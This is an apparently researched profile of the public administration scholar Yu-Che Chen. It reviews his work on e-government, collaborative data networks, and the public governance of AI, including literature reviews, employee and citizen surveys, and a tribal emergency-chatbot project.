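# Yu-Che Chen: research on digital government and the governance of AI

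## Education, university posts and research on e-government

Yu-Che Chen is a professor of public administration at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, where he directs the School of Public Administration and the Digital Governance and Analytics Lab. He studies how governments use information technology and how they organise and control that use. Since about 2019 he has increasingly studied artificial intelligence, and he co-edited *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2024). Several other researchers publish under the same name, but his ORCID, a unique identifier for researchers, is 0000-0003-2830-5589.

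The vocabulary of his field has changed during his career. *E-government*, the usual term in the 2000s, means delivering government information and services over the internet, such as letting drivers renew a registration on a state website. *Digital government* is a later, broader term for government's use of digital technology in services, administration and policy, including software that citizens never see. *Digital governance* means the rules, institutions and working relations through which public bodies and their partners manage the technology. For example, a database shared by a city and a county is part of digital government, and their agreement on who may correct an entry and who pays for the server is part of digital governance.

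*AI governance* means the rules and institutions that direct how AI is built and used. It includes regulating AI developers, as when a legislature requires a company to test its models before release. It also includes managing government's own use of AI. For example, a welfare office that buys software to rank applications must decide who checks the rankings, what to tell applicants, and who is responsible for mistakes. Chen's studies mostly concern government's own use of AI, a subject he calls the "public governance" of AI. In a 2021 review, he and his co-authors define public governance as all the rules and actions related to public policy and services.

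### From chemical engineering to public administration

Chen earned a bachelor's degree in chemical engineering at National Taiwan University in 1990, then a master's in public affairs (1993) and a doctorate in public policy (2000) at Indiana University Bloomington, according to his University of Nebraska at Omaha faculty profile, *Yu-Che Chen, Ph.D*.

Chen's dissertation was apparently about the effectiveness of voluntary programs, not computers. Voluntary programs are schemes that companies or other bodies may join without being legally required to, often in return for public recognition or lighter oversight. According to *Yu-Che Chen, Ph.D*, an entry on Academic Tree, a website where users record who supervised whom, the dissertation covered the impact of such programs and the characteristics of the bodies they target, and Rosemary O'Leary was the adviser. Anyone can edit the site, and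 the entry lists a cancer paper by a different O'Leary among its related publications, so the details deserve some caution. If they are right, Chen was already studying what organisations do when nobody can order them to cooperate, which is close to what he later asked about local governments.

He stayed at Indiana as a visiting assistant professor from 2001 to 2003, then spent three years in the political science department at Iowa State University. In 2007 he joined Northern Illinois University, which made him an associate professor in 2011. He moved to Omaha at that rank in 2014 and became a full professor in 2018. These dates come from *Yu-Che Chen*, a profile by the National Academy of Public Administration, an American body of scholars and public officials that made him a fellow in 2025.

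Chen became interim director of the school on 1 July 2024 and director on 1 July 2025, according to dated entries on the news page of the University of Nebraska at Omaha's Digital Governance and Analytics Lab. The biography on his faculty profile at the university still lists him as interim director, although the heading above it gives his title as "School Director".

The same entries help date the Isaacson Professorship, a named chair for which the university has published at least four sets of dates. The University of Nebraska at Omaha's *Dr. Yu-Che Chen*, an older profile, gives 2019 to 2022, the current profile gives 2022 to 2024, and a news item gives 2019 to 2025. But the lab reported the appointment at the time, on 1 September 2019, and in 2022 it reported a further one running from September 2022 to August 2025. Two consecutive three-year terms fit nearly all of these dates. He has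 held the Kathleen D. Seline professorship since 2025.

### Contracts, fees and neighbours

The Information Resources Management Association's *Yu-Che Chen*, a biography from his time at Northern Illinois, lists his interests as international electronic governance, the implementation of e-government, and collaboration between organisations using information technology. Most of the work was about management questions, such as who builds and pays for a service that a government has decided to put online, and what happens when the service needs data that belong to somebody else.

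Chen's research on outsourcing extended to application service providers, which run software on their own machines and rent out access over a network. Most people would now recognise this as cloud software. The IBM Center for the Business of Government's *Yu-Che Chen* lists the difficulties these firms address: a shortage of technically trained staff, the capital cost, the work of implementation and maintenance, and uncertainty about fast-changing technology. A small town that rents software does not have to guess which server it will need in five years, but it does have to write and enforce a contract, which may be hard without technical staff. Chen wrote a management report on IT outsourcing for the IBM Center, which pays academics to produce practical reports for public managers. Chen also wrote a 2007 encyclopedia chapter, *Managing IT Outsourcing for Digital Government*.

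In *Financing E-Government Business Transactions* (2008), published in *Public Administration Review*, Chen and Kurt Thurmaier, a frequent co-author, offered a framework for pricing online business services, such as filing and licensing, across a whole government. These services cost money to build and run, and a government can charge that cost to taxpayers in general or to the businesses that use them.

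The largest group of papers concerns cross-boundary collaboration, in which several agencies, levels of government or sectors work together on a system or service. The IBM Center for the Business of Government lists twelve of Chen's publications from 2006 to 2010, and at least three deal with cooperation between neighbouring local governments. With Thurmaier he studied the difficulty of building a knowledge management system for local collaboration (2007) and then interlocal agreements, the contracts by which local governments share services (2009). The 2009 paper was an empirical study of what prompts these agreements, which norms govern them and what makes them succeed. With Lois Morton and Ricardo Morse he studied how the civic structure of small towns relates to their willingness to provide services together (2008). Two of the three papers are not mainly about computers. Chen had studied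 how towns share services before he turned to shared data systems, and his later questions about data reflect that earlier work.

Other publications are more technical. A 2010 report for the IBM Center presents case studies of governments that adopted XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), a standard that labels each figure in a financial report so that a computer can read it. It is useful only if the companies that file reports and the agencies that receive them use the same labels, so it too depends on cooperation between organisations. A paper from the same year covers integrated information systems for citizen services. Chen and Jun-Yi Hsieh also compared e-governance in Taiwan and the United States (2009).

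Chen wrote about citizens mainly in two 2006 papers with Daniela Dimitrova. In one, they profiled the people who take up e-government services and considered how psychological characteristics, civic-mindedness and sources of information influence uptake. In the other, they examined how citizens deal with government through web portals.

Chen wrote one of his four books alone, *Managing Digital Governance: Issues, Challenges, and Solutions* (Routledge, 2017), and edited the others with colleagues. Its title also reflects a change in his vocabulary from "e-government" to "digital governance". His post at Northern Illinois was in "E-Government and Public Management", but by 2018 he was describing himself in an article as an associate professor of digital governance.

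### The Omaha lab and its shared transport data

At Omaha, Chen directed what was then the Global Digital Governance Lab, with his colleague Jooho Lee as associate director. Much of its work was local and small. A $9,400 grant in 2015 and 2016 supported a project on social media in emergency management, and a $20,000 grant supported work on modelling interdependent systems that can withstand shocks. A much larger project, on rural transit in Nebraska, received $2.4 million over five years (2017 to 2021). For that project, the lab worked with the state's transport department and the University of Nebraska at Kearney, and managed a public website with transit information. According to his profiles, Chen has had a part in more than $3.5 million of outside grants over his career. The transit project makes up about two-thirds of that total if it is counted in full.

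The study that best shows how Chen works came from one of the small grants. In *Collaborative data networks for public service*, Chen and Lee (2018) examined how to run a network of organisations that pool data to provide information and support decisions. More than 400 metropolitan areas in the United States have such networks. In transport, for example, commuters cross city, county and sometimes state lines, so forecasting traffic requires counts from all the governments along the way, and none of them can order the others to supply those counts.

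Chen and Lee built their framework from three bodies of research that had developed mostly separately. Research on collaborative governance deals with how public bodies and outside parties reach decisions together. Research on network management covers what managers can do when a group's members do not report to them. Studies of cross-boundary information sharing examine why agencies do or do not share data. The framework describes how five elements drawn from this research affect one another: the context of the network, its management, the dynamics of collaboration among its members, its technology, and its performance. On this view, a data network depends on more than its technology, because a better database may do little for members who do not trust one another with the contents.

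They then used the framework to study one case in depth, a metropolitan transportation data network, with help from staff at the Metropolitan Area Planning Agency and others in the network. The agency plans transport for greater Omaha and for Council Bluffs, across the Missouri River in Iowa. A 2014 memorandum of agreement links it to the local bus operator and the Nebraska and Iowa transport departments.

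The *2013 Metropolitan Area Planning Agency External Travel Survey*, which was separate from Chen and Lee's research, shows the kind of data that circulate in this setting. According to the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory that archives transport data, the agency wanted to know how people travelled into, out of and within the region. It combined nine methods of survey and data collection, including Bluetooth readings, roadside interviews, postcards and vehicle counts, and gathered records from 729 participants. The Federal Highway Administration and both states' transport departments co-sponsored the work. The results fed the agency's travel-demand model, the software planners use to estimate future traffic. All the sponsors had an interest in the model, and none could have produced it as well alone.

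Chen and Lee call their case study exploratory, and its findings are only suggestions for improving the performance of data networks. Because the study covers one network, it cannot establish whether good management caused good performance or whether both came from something else, such as a long habit of cooperation between Omaha and its neighbours. Testing this would require several networks in similar settings with different styles of management, but Chen and Lee had a $9,900 grant from their own college that lasted less than a year.

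Another reason to be careful about extending the results is that federal law requires a transport planning organisation in every urban area of more than 50,000 people. The Omaha agency fills that role, so its network has a hub that cannot simply dissolve when members fall out. A network that police departments or hospitals set up by choice has no such hub, and the same advice might not work there. The framework is still useful as a list of things to check before blaming the software, and it does not depend on any particular technology.

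### Who gets to use the supercomputers

Chen has asked similar questions about cyberinfrastructure, the shared computers, data, networks and staff that support scientific research. Few universities can afford their own supercomputer, so the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of basic research outside medicine, has long paid for systems that researchers across the country can use. These included the TeraGrid and its successor, XSEDE (the Extreme Science and Engineering Discovery Environment).

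Knepper and Chen (2016), in *Situating cyberinfrastructure in the public realm*, traced how the first project turned into the second. They drew on the theory of public management networks and on research on virtual organisations, whose members sit in different institutions and work together largely online. They concluded that their cases confirm that hierarchy is useful when a network has to deal with complexity. They also found that a network gains capacity when its members are expert at using information technology to govern it, especially if the tools are well tried. The same tools can monitor both the services and the health of the network. Common standards between organisations make it easier for their systems to work together, so that the network can last while individual members come and go.

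The two cases provide less evidence than two unrelated ones would, because XSEDE grew out of TeraGrid and inherited much from it. An independent network that had managed without hierarchy, or had tried to and failed, would have been more informative. But the paper does achieve its stated aim of placing scientific computing among the problems of public administration.

The dissertation of Richard Knepper, the co-author, *Shifting Modalities of Use in the XSEDE Project*, is an ethnography of XSEDE's users, managers and staff. He observed that XSEDE's way of providing services suited traditional high-performance computing well, but saw signs that research was moving towards other ways of using computers.

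Chen's later project with Knepper, "Data-enabled Pathways to Equity in Cyberinfrastructure Utilization for Scientific Discovery", addresses unequal use of advanced computing among American universities and colleges. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funded it with about $280,000 from 15 March 2024. Chen leads the project, and the co-investigators are Knepper, by then at Cornell University, and the Omaha mathematician Xiaoyue Cheng. Manish Parashar, then head of the NSF's cyberinfrastructure office, had already argued in the foundation's *Democratizing science through advanced cyberinfrastructure* that democratising science requires attention to equity. According to the article, many fields now depend on very large data sets, so scientists who cannot get access to the data and tools cannot take part, and the barriers are technical, cultural and geographic.

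The project's end date is unclear. The University of Nebraska at Omaha's *National Science Grant 2024* announced a one-year project ending on 28 February 2025, but Chen's faculty profile lists 28 February 2027. An extension, which research funders often grant, would explain the difference, but neither source mentions one.

### The turn to AI, 2019 to 2021

Chen's move towards AI can first be dated to July 2019, when he became a co-editor of a special issue of the journal *Government Information Quarterly* on public governance in the age of artificial intelligence. The project led to the 2021 review. On 1 August 2019 the lab took its present name, the Digital Governance and Analytics Lab, to show that data analysis was now one of its priorities. In 2020 he taught a new course, Public Policy and Governance of Artificial Intelligence.

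In 2021, the university gave him a two-year grant of approximately $80,000 to study the transparency and fairness of AI in government decision-making. This was about eight times what he and Lee had received for the transport study. Transparency and fairness, like accountability and efficiency, are what scholars of public administration call public values, which are things that citizens may expect government to uphold.

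He also continued to work on other subjects. The transit project ran until the end of 2021, and in the same year he and Chenyu Huang published research on drone users in American cities. The project headings used by the University of Nebraska at Omaha's *Digital Governance and Analytics Lab* do little to date the change, because the lab lists both the supercomputing project and a study of whether hobbyists obey the rules for flying drones under "Artificial Intelligence".

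Some of the older questions return in the AI research, most clearly cooperation across boundaries. The University of Nebraska at Omaha's *UNO Awarded $750,000 NSF Grant for Pioneering Collaborative AI Chatbot Governance* (2023) describes a project on chatbots for emergency management that brings together the US government and tribal nations. Its formal title refers to a "collaborative design framework" for "cross-sovereignty software accountability". Much of the problem resembles the one Chen and Lee studied, which involved a traffic model, two states and a bus company. A 2023 paper on whether citizens intend to follow the recommendations of a government-backed AI system continues the 2006 interest in which citizens take up online services. The early work on outsourcing is harder to trace. None of the AI papers and projects on Chen's faculty profile mentions outsourcing in its title, although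 governments buy much of their AI from private firms.

Chen's profile lists the public governance of AI, cyberinfrastructure governance and collaborative digital governance as current interests. He does not describe the AI work there as a continuation of his earlier research. That connection is an inference from the topics he has studied, and it is strong for collaboration but weaker for the other topics.

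## Reviews of research on AI in government

Two of Chen's publications on AI are largely about other people's research. Both contain a systematic literature review, in which reviewers set rules for finding, selecting and analysing studies and publish those rules so that others can repeat the work. In an ordinary literature review, reviewers may discuss whatever they happen to have read.

A systematic review can establish what researchers have and have not studied, and what methods they used. It can establish much less about AI itself unless the underlying studies measured its effects. If ten papers predict that AI will save governments money, a review can report those predictions, but they are not evidence that any government has saved money. When many studies have measured the same effect in similar ways, reviewers can combine the results statistically. Chen and his co-authors did not attempt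 this, and in 2021 they would have had very few results to combine.

### From 107 search results to 26 studies

Zuiderwijk, Chen and Salem (2021) reviewed research on AI in government in *Implications of the use of artificial intelligence in public governance*. In April 2020 they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of academic work, and the Digital Government Reference Library, which covers only research on digital government. They combined terms for AI, such as "machine learning" and "facial recognition", with terms for government, and included journal articles and conference papers in English from 2010 onwards.

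The library search returned 47 results, Web of Science 22, and Scopus 68, of which the authors kept 30. A second search in November 2020 added eight, bringing the total to 107, or 85 without duplicates. At least two authors then read each title and abstract, and kept a paper only if AI, its use by government, and its implications for public governance were all main topics. That left 37. After reading these in full, they dropped 11 that had weak methods, offered only the author's opinion, strayed from the subject, or were only short poster descriptions.

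The review treats the final number of papers, 26, as a finding in itself, because it shows how little research existed. It also complains that many of the rejected papers had AI in the title but were about something else, which it calls a "dishonest practice".

All 26 studies had appeared within the previous three years. Sixteen used literature review, far more than used any other method. Twenty-one were qualitative, two were quantitative and three mixed both. Only one had made its data public. Four named a theory, and none set out to test or extend one. The authors suggest that existing theories may have been too general to apply, that governments were not yet using AI widely, and that scholars had only just turned their attention to the subject.

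### What the studies hoped for and feared

The authors sorted the benefits they found into nine kinds. Four concern the internal work of government: efficiency, data processing, decision-making, and detecting risks such as fraud. Two concern the public, who get better services and easier communication with officials. The other three are economic gains, benefits to society at large, and sustainability, for example through better management of a city's natural resources.

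They sorted the challenges into eight kinds:

- data that are missing, poor or hard to combine
- organisation and management, as when agencies resist sharing data
- skills, chiefly a shortage of staff who understand AI
- interpretation, when officials cannot make sense of a system's output
- ethics and legitimacy, including privacy and discrimination
- politics, law and policy, including uncertainty about who is accountable
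- effects on society, such as lost jobs and wider inequality
- economics, including the cost of the infrastructure

The two lists do not establish whether the benefits of AI in government outweigh the harms. Trust appears on both, since some of the studies predicted that AI would raise citizens' trust in government and others predicted a lack of trust. Efficiency is the first benefit listed, but one study also listed it as a source of economic damage. Neither list shows how often an effect occurs or how large it is.

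The categories also overlap. Opacity, for example, is a problem of interpretation that can become a problem of accountability. Suppose a benefits office buys software that scores claims for the risk of fraud, and an official suspends a payment because the score is high. When the claimant asks why, the official can repeat the score but cannot explain what produced it. The claimant then has nothing specific to dispute, and a supervisor cannot tell whether the official used good judgement or simply followed the score. One of the studies that Zuiderwijk and colleagues reviewed warned that officials in this position may become mediators instead of decision-makers. The official signed the decision, a company built the model and another agency may have supplied the data, so each can blame the others.

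Another reviewed study distinguished two causes of opacity. The technique may be too complex to understand, or trade-secret law may protect the code. An agency can negotiate for access to the code when it signs the contract, but access will not help much if nobody can understand the model.

### The research agenda and the special issue

The authors based fifteen recommendations on these results, eight on how to do the research and seven on what to study. They acknowledge that other scholars might have made slightly different ones.

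On process, they asked researchers to stop using AI terms for show, to study specific kinds of AI, to use more varied methods, and to develop concepts for the public sector instead of borrowing them from business. They also wanted more empirical work, a shift from exploratory to explanatory studies, open data, and attention to how research on e-government had matured. That field, in which Chen had worked, had also begun with little theory or rigour.

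The call for researchers to specify the kind of AI they study is probably the most important of the eight. Nine of the 26 studies discussed only AI in general. A finding about a chatbot that answers questions on parking permits may be of no use to an office that uses a model to predict which children are in danger, and if the researcher writes only "AI", a reader cannot tell whether the finding applies. The review also recommended the same precision about countries, policy areas and levels of government, so that later reviewers could compare results.

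On content, they called for:

- stronger theory
- workable plans and targets for national AI strategies
- research on managing risk
- better communication with the people affected
- attention to more forms of governance than voluntary standards and self-regulation
- ways to measure the performance and impact of government AI
- studies of what happens when its use grows

Measurement matters most here because without it nobody can confirm any of the listed benefits. Under strategies, the authors also asked for research on trade-offs between values, such as transparency and performance.

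The review introduced the special issue of *Government Information Quarterly* that Chen co-edited, which grew out of a 2019 conference on digital government research. The editors invited thirteen conference papers, and three passed two rounds of review. The first surveyed 379 users of an AI-based service for administrative approvals in Chengdu, China, and found that personalisation, attractive design and trust in government were associated with a better experience. The second used illustrative cases to show how AI might change each stage of policymaking, from setting the agenda to evaluating results. The third described a machine-learning system trained to find open-data portals among about 2.5 billion web pages. Only the first measured how people respond to a government's AI, so the special issue had the same shortage that its introduction described.

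### Weak points in the search

The authors kept only 30 Scopus results because relevance, as ranked by Scopus, fell sharply after the first 20. This cut-off is hard to defend. There were only 38 more abstracts to read, and six of the final 26 studies came from Scopus alone, so the discarded results may well have included a few more relevant studies. Anyone repeating the search would also need Scopus to produce the same ranking.

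The choice of database also affects which research a review covers. *When AI Classifies* (2026) compares the most common terms in research on AI and public administration in Web of Science and OpenAlex. "Students", "education" and "social workers" are among the top ten terms from titles and abstracts in OpenAlex, but none is in the top twenty in Web of Science. Zuiderwijk and colleagues noticed similar differences among the databases they used, and recommend searching several.

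The reviewers deliberately left out computer science because they expected its papers to deal with technical problems rather than government. They invited computer scientists to repeat the search in computer science journals. The review may therefore miss technical work on bias and explanation, which bears directly on two of its eight challenges.

The search terms are a weaker point. They did not include "algorithm" or "chatbot". The authors argue that recent papers on those subjects would have mentioned AI anyway, but they searched only titles in Web of Science and Scopus. A 2019 article by L. Andrews on public administration and public value "in the age of the algorithm" has none of the AI terms in its title and is not among the 26.

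Sixteen of the studies were themselves literature reviews, so much of the evidence is second-hand. The paper therefore lists only benefits and challenges that a study's own authors had argued for, not those they had merely cited. This prevents some double counting, but a benefit or challenge that a study argued for was not necessarily observed.

The search also ended two years before ChatGPT appeared. The review urged caution about its findings because the studies were few and the field was changing quickly, and it recommended adding policy documents, which can be more current than journals. Parts of the list are now dated. Data come first among the challenges, for instance, but Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, point out that an agency buying a general-purpose model does not need its own training data. It becomes dependent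 on the supplier instead. This is more a reason to update the review than a criticism of it, since the later research did not yet exist.

The counts of methods and theories are the paper's most reliable findings. Including a few missing studies would probably not have changed the conclusion that the field is mostly qualitative.

### Public values and the views of government employees

Chen's second review is about public values. The political scientist Barry Bozeman defines these as what a society broadly agrees on about the rights and benefits citizens should have, the obligations they owe to the state and one another, and the principles on which governments should act. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) applies his definition to AI. The agreement is often loose. Ganapati and Desouza (2024) call the concept contested, and scholars differ in which public values they list.

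Chen, Ahn and Wang (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Values*, reviewed research on how public-sector AI affects public values and then surveyed government employees. The review's tables cite 52 works and cover thirteen values in three groups. The first group concerns duty to citizens and the law. The second concerns service and consists of transparency, effectiveness and efficiency. The third and largest concerns relations with society and includes accountability, privacy, equality, fairness and due process.

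Sixteen works address transparency, sixteen address accountability to the public, and two address efficiency. These counts reflect what scholars of AI governance write about, which may differ from what matters most to someone waiting for a decision on a benefit claim.

The governance problems also fall into three groups: threats to public values, trouble with data and outcomes, and wider social problems such as job losses and the replacement of human discretion. Lack of transparency is cited most often, in nine works. The proposed solutions range from explainable AI (systems whose results people can understand) to audits, oversight committees and collaboration between organisations. The authors stress participation and collaboration in their summary, but in their table more works support regulation (eight) than collaborative governance (five) or stakeholder participation (two).

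The evidence on employees comes from a national survey of 323 people in the United States. The paper cites an article on the uses and limits of Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so the respondents may have been recruited there. If so, they volunteered and may not be typical of government staff.

About 78% of respondents expected AI to bring a substantial or transformative improvement in efficiency. The figure was 65% for effectiveness, 61% for decision-making and 54% for accountability. These numbers probably overstate optimism about AI, because the four possible answers ran from "no improvement" to "transformative" and so gave employees no way to report that they expected AI to make things worse, for example by making officials less accountable.

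Other questions asked about possible harms, and the answers were less positive. About 48% of the employees agreed at least slightly that AI was likely to harm transparency, while 31% disagreed. About 51% agreed that it would take away their discretion. 75% wanted government managers to have information about how the algorithms were developed, and 64% wanted the public to have it.

The survey gives weaker support for participation. Respondents chose the stage at which officials and the public should take part, and 24% chose every stage for the public. But the five answers did not include "no stage", so the results indicate when employees would involve citizens, not whether they would.

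The questions quoted in the paper also refer simply to "AI" or "the AI system", so one employee picturing a chatbot and another picturing a fraud detector could give the same answer for different reasons. Chen and his co-authors had warned against such generality two years earlier.

### Which gaps remain

The shortage of research is over. *The rise of algorithmic governance and the dual revolution* (2026) covers 694 articles from Web of Science alone. The search rules differ, so the number cannot show exactly how much the field has grown since 2021, but nobody would now call it small. There is even enough work on single values to review separately, as Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Holding AI-Based Systems Accountable in the Public Sector*, did for accountability. (The second author is Tzuhao Chen.)

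The literature has grown, but its conclusions are not always better supported. *The rise of algorithmic governance and the dual revolution* argues that the pursuit of efficiency "inevitably" leads to conflicts over power and values. A review can show that many authors report such conflicts, but not that they are inevitable. Other reviewers are still sorting challenges into groups. *AI Integration in the Public Sector* (2026), which covers fifty articles from 2021 to 2025, uses four groups, compared with eight in the 2021 review.

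The call for precision about kinds of AI has had the clearest test, and the result is discouraging. Rystrøm and colleagues divide systems into five types according to what officials and citizens can do with them:

- hand-coded systems follow rules that people wrote
- glass-box systems learn rules from data, but experts can inspect them
- black-box systems learn rules that even experts cannot follow
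- general-purpose systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, can be adapted to many tasks
- agentic systems take a series of actions on their own

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, scores the risk of child abuse with a glass-box model, so an auditor can see which factors raise a family's score. New York City's chatbot for businesses wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. It ran on general-purpose models from outside suppliers, and auditors had no list of factors to check.

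They then examined 91 of the most cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025. In 55% they could not tell which type of system the authors had studied. In 31% the authors motivated the work with one type of system and studied another, and in 41% the authors drew conclusions broader than their evidence supported. None of these rates changed significantly over the period.

The standard was strict, since one faulty claim was enough to mark a paper, and the most cited papers may include too many reviews and conceptual pieces. But the second reader of each paper could only remove criticisms, not add them, so the true rates may be higher. The field does not seem to have followed the advice given in 2021, at least in its best-known work.

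The field has done better on methods. Rystrøm and colleagues discuss an experiment comparing decisions made by fixed rules with decisions based on data, and a study which found that people hold an agency more responsible for a system built in-house than for one it outsourced. Evidence from working systems remains harder to find. *Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Public Administration* (2025), by researchers at the University of Ljubljana, started from 3,149 documents and concentrated on the 200 most cited. The researchers still describe a lack of evidence on putting AI into practice, and they added cases from a European Commission database to partly make up for it. The 2021 authors had similarly recommended looking beyond journals.

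Theory has advanced a little. Madan and Ashok (2022), in *AI adoption and diffusion in public administration*, list as a keyword absorptive capacity, a concept from management research that refers to an organisation's ability to take in and use new knowledge. *Resolving value conflicts in public AI governance* (2025) offers a method for cases in which values such as accuracy and transparency conflict and cannot be measured on a common scale. One step is to discard any option if another is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. A government may still have to choose among several options that each sacrifice something different.

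Measurement remains the widest gap in this research, and newer systems have widened it. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) concludes that the standard tests for agentic AI do not meet the public sector's needs. Rystrøm and colleagues likewise know of no evaluation that accurately measures how well such systems handle administrative work. None of the 91 papers they reviewed studied an agentic system, and only eleven studied general-purpose systems. They chose papers by citations, which works against recent research, so they may have missed some studies. Meanwhile, Estonia is upgrading its government chatbot, Bürokratt, to answer citizens' questions by looking up information across the state's databases.

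## Surveys of employees and citizens, and a project with tribal nations

The 2021 review called for more empirical research on AI in government. Chen has since worked on surveys of government employees and citizens, and on a project to design an emergency chatbot with Native American tribes.

### Which employees support AI

Chen and Michael Ahn of the University of Massachusetts Boston studied government employees. They started with an overview, *Artificial intelligence in government* (Ahn and Chen, 2020), in which they compared AI with earlier technologies that had transformed society and discussed how governments were using it and what problems it would bring.

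Two years later, in *Digital transformation toward AI-augmented public administration*, Ahn and Chen (2022) used a survey of current US government employees to examine which factors were associated with willingness to use AI. One was whether employees expected AI to make their work more efficient and effective. Another was their view of its long-term future: whether it would assist workers or compete with them, whether it would benefit or harm humanity, and whether it could ever make moral judgements. A substantial share of the employees had already used some form of AI at work, and this experience had a strong positive association with support. The article appeared seven months before ChatGPT, and employees may have answered the survey before April 2021, when the two researchers gave a talk on administrators' perceptions of AI, according to the University of Nebraska at Omaha.

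Unsurprisingly, people favour a tool they expect to save them work. The association with long-term views is more interesting, because the future of humanity has little bearing on whether a county should buy mail-sorting software. Employees may have been reacting to the idea of AI. If so, a manager who introduces a modest tool may meet objections unrelated to it.

Ahn and Chen conclude that governments should train employees in AI to improve both their understanding and their view of it, but their survey only weakly supports this advice. Employees who tried AI may have come to like it, but employees who already liked it were also more likely to try it, and a one-time survey cannot separate the two effects. Rank could also explain part of the association between experience with AI and support for it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) cites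 research in which public managers accepted AI as a decision aid more readily than other staff did. If managers also get new software first, experience and support would rise together even if neither caused the other.

Training also differs from experience. Someone who has used translation software for a year knows whether it saves time, which an afternoon course cannot teach. A good course might lower support by showing employees how often a system makes mistakes. An agency could test the advice by training a randomly chosen half of its offices first, then comparing support and use in the two halves some months later.

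### Approval without much use

Later evidence from Taiwan suggests that willingness to use AI is a poor substitute for data on use. In the doctoral dissertation *Three Cheers for AI*, Lin (2026) combined a national online survey of civil servants with twelve interviews about chatbots such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini. Lin started from a standard model of technology adoption, in which people intend to use a tool if they expect it to be useful and easy, if others encourage them, and if their organisation supports them. Intention then leads to use.

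The survey produced nearly the opposite result. Civil servants with stronger intentions to use the chatbots reported using them less, and all four of the model's main factors were negatively associated with intention. Trust in the chatbots was associated with stronger intention, but this did not explain the reversal.

Lin considers whether so many reversed results could reflect a problem with the measurements, and reports that other versions of the statistical model did not easily remove the pattern. A more ordinary explanation comes from the interviews, in which civil servants described using chatbots occasionally, for particular tasks, and having to check the answers. An official can approve of AI and still have little work that suits it. Lin concludes that stated intention mostly captures general approval, while use depends on the task, the burden of checking facts, and the organisation's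 constraints.

Even if the reversal does not appear in other countries, agencies should be careful about predicting use from the 2022 findings. Research has also turned to what employees actually do. The studies Lin cites include a 2025 survey of British public sector professionals by Bright and colleagues and a 2025 study of Korean agencies by Cho, Hur and Kim. The British survey's title calls generative AI "already widespread" in the public sector, and the Korean study examines how organisational support connects trust in chatbots with their adoption. If Lin's interviewees are typical, an agency would gain more from finding tasks in which answers are quick to check than from trying to improve attitudes.

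### Citizens' trust in government AI

Chen studied citizens' responses to AI with Yi-Fan Wang, who joined his lab as a doctoral student in 2021, and Shih-Yi Chien, who works on information systems at National Chengchi University in Taiwan. Chien had lectured at the lab in 2019 on how people work with automated systems. *Citizens' Intention to Follow Recommendations from a Government-Supported AI-enabled System* (Wang, Chen and Chien, 2023) examined whether people would follow such a system's advice, using travel recommendations during the COVID-19 pandemic as the example.

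Wang and colleagues proposed a model that links citizens' perceptions of the system to their trust, and their trust to their intention to follow its instructions. According to a summary by Bullock and colleagues, who include Wang, citizens' intention to follow the instructions depended on their trust in the information the AI produced, and that trust depended on how transparent they thought the AI was.

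Intention has the same weakness here as in the surveys of employees, because a person may sincerely plan to follow travel advice and then not follow it.

A more serious problem is that people's trust in a system does not show whether its advice is good. Suppose a system uses two-week-old infection counts and wrongly tells people that a region is safe to visit. The more they trust it, the more of them will travel and fall ill. Someone would have to compare the system's recommendations with later infection rates to find out whether it deserves trust. Perceived transparency does not show this either, since an explanation can seem clear and still omit the age of the data.

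People may also trust a government's AI because they already trust the government's procedures, local offices or political leaders. Researchers call this trust transfer. It is reasonable if the government tests its systems carefully, but a popular mayor can also lead people to trust an untested chatbot.

Trust in one use of AI may not extend to another. Bullock and colleagues cite a study in which Japanese residents trusted AI more on waste collection than on parental support, and other research in which citizens trusted human agents more than machines on tax. Findings about travel advice may therefore be a poor guide to trust in a system that decides benefit claims.

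In their own analysis of a nationally representative American survey from 2023, people who trusted the government were more likely to favour regulating AI, while people who trusted AI companies and the technology were less inclined to support restrictions. These are associations, but they raise the possibility that campaigns to build trust in AI could weaken support for the rules meant to make it trustworthy.

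Consultants have drawn more optimistic conclusions from surveys. Carrasco, Littig and colleagues (2026) state in the title of their report on the Boston Consulting Group's latest international survey of citizens that citizens are open to public AI services and that governments "must seize the opportunity". The firm advises governments, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Citizens' openness makes AI easier to introduce, but it is not a reason to introduce any particular system.

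### One chatbot and two governments

The National Science Foundation awarded the tribal project $749,232 for the period from 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2026, according to Penn State's *DASS*, a record of the award. Chen leads the project. Chun-Hua Tsai, a specialist in human-computer interaction, leads the technical design. Edouardo Zendejas, a lawyer who co-founded the university's tribal management programme, advises on emergency management and on relations between tribes and the United States. The team aimed to produce a framework for holding software accountable across sovereign governments and a working AI chatbot for emergencies in indigenous communities.

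The practical problem is largely money and paperwork. Tsai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Co-Design Smart Disaster Management Systems with Indigenous Communities*, explain that federal disaster law long treated tribes as local governments, so they had to seek aid through the states. In 2013, after Hurricane Sandy, Congress allowed them to ask the president directly for a disaster declaration. A tribe that does so needs an emergency plan and a mitigation plan, and must assess the damage before the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) checks it. It must also pay 10% to 25% of the costs and record its in-kind contributions, such as labour.

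Many tribes lack the staff and money for this and rely on a state's declaration instead. Tribes may also choose to do so. FEMA gives the example of Hurricane Ian, when the tribal nations in Florida came under the state's emergency declaration but could have pursued their own. A chatbot that collects photographs and descriptions of damage might make these requirements easier to meet, though they would still apply.

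It would also raise difficult questions about responsibility. Suppose the chatbot loses the photographs of a flooded house, and FEMA then leaves that house out of its damage estimate. The tribal council can dismiss its own emergency manager, but it has no power to discipline a FEMA official. FEMA can reject the tribe's figures but can't give the tribe orders. The transport agencies that Chen studied around Omaha couldn't give one another orders either, but the tribe, unlike those agencies, is a nation that another nation forced off its land.

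Chen, Tsai and Zendejas (2025), in *Multi-level Collaborative Governance Framework for Designing Accountable AI Systems for Emergency Management*, add that the two governments may judge the same system by different standards. Federal officials will probably look at what federal law requires, while tribes tend to consider their own conditions and needs.

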